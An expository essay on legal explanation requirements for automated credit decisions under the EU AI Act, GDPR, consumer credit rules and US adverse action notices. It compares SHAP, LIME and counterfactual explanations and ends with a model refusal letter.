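Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarizes it as a duty to give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision.

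It is not clear whether this right already applies. An amendment in July 2026 moved the obligations for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. This matters less for consumer loans, because the credit directive already requires a similar explanation.

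### Principal reasons in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice giving its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues quote the rule's official interpretation, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and weakened a related discrimination rule in 2026, but the duty to give reasons has not changed.

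Lenders may choose their own method for picking reasons, and the official interpretation gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The bank would name income as its main reason for refusing the woman if it compared her with applicants it only just approved, but savings if it compared her with the average applicant.

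### Which methods fit which duty

| Duty | What the person should get | What helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which data the lender used, and how | A plain description of the procedure, with counterfactuals | A counterfactual mentions only the data it changes |
| Consumer credit directive | The logic, risks and effect of the automated assessment, and a review | The same, with an attribution for the main reasons | A person still has to carry out the review |
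| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An attribution with its baseline stated | What the loan officer contributed |
| US adverse action notice | The principal reasons | An attribution compared with a just-approved applicant | How much would have to change |

LIME fits the European duties poorly because its coefficients belong to a second model that only approximates the procedure "actually applied". On a scale from 1 to 5 for naming only features that influence the output, Sovrano and colleagues give LIME 2 and exact SHAP values 5. The counterfactual method DiCE also gets 5, but only 1 for stability. Sovrano and colleagues drafted these scores with ChatGPT and then revised them using the literature, and they warn that the results don't prove compliance. The 5 for SHAP also depends on the value function, because conditional values give credit to features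 the model doesn't use.

### How one bank picks its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense as reasons, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
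3. Divide the difference in the log odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using single-baseline Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

The law supports using a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show people where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the Wells Fargo researchers' example uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

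The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's log odds by 4, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If she is 3.5 above the limit for approval and the bank has recorded her credit use wrongly, fixing that entry would get her approved, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

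Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite fault. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the two rankings. A bank could reduce the problem by running both and naming any factor near the top of either.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

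The bank decides whatever the law leaves open. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider this a fundamental objection to using post-hoc explanations to meet legal duties. People who debug a model together all want the most revealing explanation, but the bank has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest, because a refused applicant may use it to challenge the bank.

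The bank can do this without lying. Suppose it suspects that its debt records are unreliable. It can name savings or income, depending on the comparison it picks, and add that €4,000 more in savings would have been enough. Every statement is true, but none draws her attention to the debt. An auditor who repeated the calculations would find no error.

Bordt and colleagues see little point in auditing the explanations themselves. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an examiner with enough access to do more could test the model's decisions directly. They conclude that a society that won't accept this much discretion has to forbid black-box models and require readable or otherwise constrained ones. That would not be enough in this example, because the bank's formula is already very readable and the bank still has all these options unless it shows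 her the formula.

Later proposals limit the bank's choice or give it to someone else. Shanklin and colleagues want whoever evaluates an explanation to state the comparison behind it and justify that comparison from the setting, which would rule out switching baselines to suit the case. Under the 2025 judgment, an authority or court can see what the company wants to keep secret, but only once a dispute reaches them. Huang and Grote would let the applicant rely on any true counterfactual, including one the bank didn't choose, but she would have to find it first.

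### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues would give applicants different information altogether, because someone contesting a decision needs evidence that it was wrong. They define a wrong decision by the bank's own standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with her true features x, and τ the probability the bank requires. The bank has only a model p̂ and the features on file, x̃, so it approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ. The decision is

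- **normatively contestable** if it differs from y, for example because the bank refused someone who would have repaid
- **epistemically contestable** if it differs from the decision that p(x) > τ would give

A bank that accepts these standards has reason to reverse such a decision without a court case. The definition does not cover challenges to the standards themselves, such as a complaint that accurate predictions reflect past discrimination.

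An explanation can conflict with an applicant's sense of how lending should work. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, the conflict only establishes an error somewhere near her file:

- **Counterfactual:** €50 more in savings would have got her the loan, and people that similar should get the same decision. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.
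- **LIME:** Asking for a larger loan seems to raise her chance of approval. If larger loans are never safer and LIME fits closely enough, some of the model's probabilities nearby are wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision.
- **Anchor:** The model refuses nearly everyone with debts like hers, and she thinks a salary like hers should be sufficient for approval. If enough people fit both rules, the model wrongly refuses some of them.

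Most models make errors somewhere, so none of this is much of an argument for reversing the decision to refuse her. In the anchor example, an applicant who could prove that her rule was right and that she satisfied it would not need the anchor to make her case.

They propose three kinds of evidence instead. For the first, the bank retrains its model many times with different arbitrary choices, such as random seeds, and reports how many of the resulting models would approve her. Suppose 30 out of 100 would. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models get it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. This is a good reason for a person to review the case, but hardly enough to reverse the refusal, since 70 of the models would still refuse her.

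Wrong data gives the applicant much stronger evidence against a refusal. To use it, she needs to see her file and run the model on a limited number of other inputs (what-if access). If she can prove that her true figures differ from those in the file, and the model approves her with the true figures, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model.

She can also bring evidence about something the model doesn't consider, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal decisions are wrong no more often when they are based on more evidence. That holds for a threshold of one half, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group in which everyone has a 91% chance. New evidence splits the group into halves with 89% and 93%. The bank now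 refuses the 89% half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises from 9% to 48%. The total cost of its mistakes can't rise, however, if a default costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal, as a 90% threshold implies. More evidence therefore helps the bank on average but doesn't always help applicants.

They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all this already. The case is strongest for the file, because the Court of Justice confirmed that people can check the data about them. The credit directive also supports bringing new evidence, since it lets consumers state their view and request a review. What-if access goes further than the judgment, which mentions variations in the data but not a right for the applicant to choose them. The judgment also doesn't require a bank to train extra models.

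### The case for counterfactuals

Counterfactuals have practical advantages over these kinds of evidence. In one sentence, a bank can tell people what would have had to be different, which is often what they want to know. A counterfactual also reveals little about a complicated model. Bordt and colleagues grant that post-hoc methods don't require disclosing the model, but Freiesleben and colleagues concede that what-if access may expose proprietary information. They also concede that training more models and responding to every applicant's evidence costs money. If what-if access returned the score, an applicant could work out the bank's whole three-feature formula from four well-chosen queries. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less per query.

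The two approaches also overlap, because a what-if query tests a counterfactual that the applicant has chosen. If her file lists a debt she has already repaid, she can test the file without it and back up the result with proof of repayment. Counterfactuals are therefore useful for contesting a decision, as long as the applicant can choose some of them.

### What the notice should contain

For the refused applicant, the bank could write:

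| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who decided | A computer score decided your application. No employee reviewed it. |
| Data | Income €32,000, savings €1,000, debts €6,000, each with its source and date. |
| Procedure | Income and savings raise the score and debts lower it. You scored 43 and needed 55. |
| Main reasons | Compared with an applicant we only just approved, you lost 8 points on income, 3 on savings and 2 on debts. |
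| What would have changed the result | Any one of these, with the rest of your file unchanged: €12,000 more income, €4,000 more savings, or no debts. |
| Limits | These figures apply to our current model. We will honour them until a stated date, or we can't promise that they will still apply when you reapply. |
| How to contest | Send proof of any wrong figure, or other evidence that you can repay. We will rescore corrected figures, and a named employee will review the decision. |

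If the letter gives one counterfactual for every feature, the bank can't choose which ones to mention. With dozens of features the letter would be too long, so it could instead give the few smallest changes and let the applicant test others. The bank should also check that the reasons are stable before sending them, and report near-ties as ties.

This letter would let her work out the entire formula. A bank that wants to keep its formula secret could leave out the points, but she could still work out how much each feature counts relative to the others. A few such figures would reveal much less about a model with many features and interactions.

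If she paid off the €6,000 last year, she can spot the mistake in the list of data and send proof of repayment.
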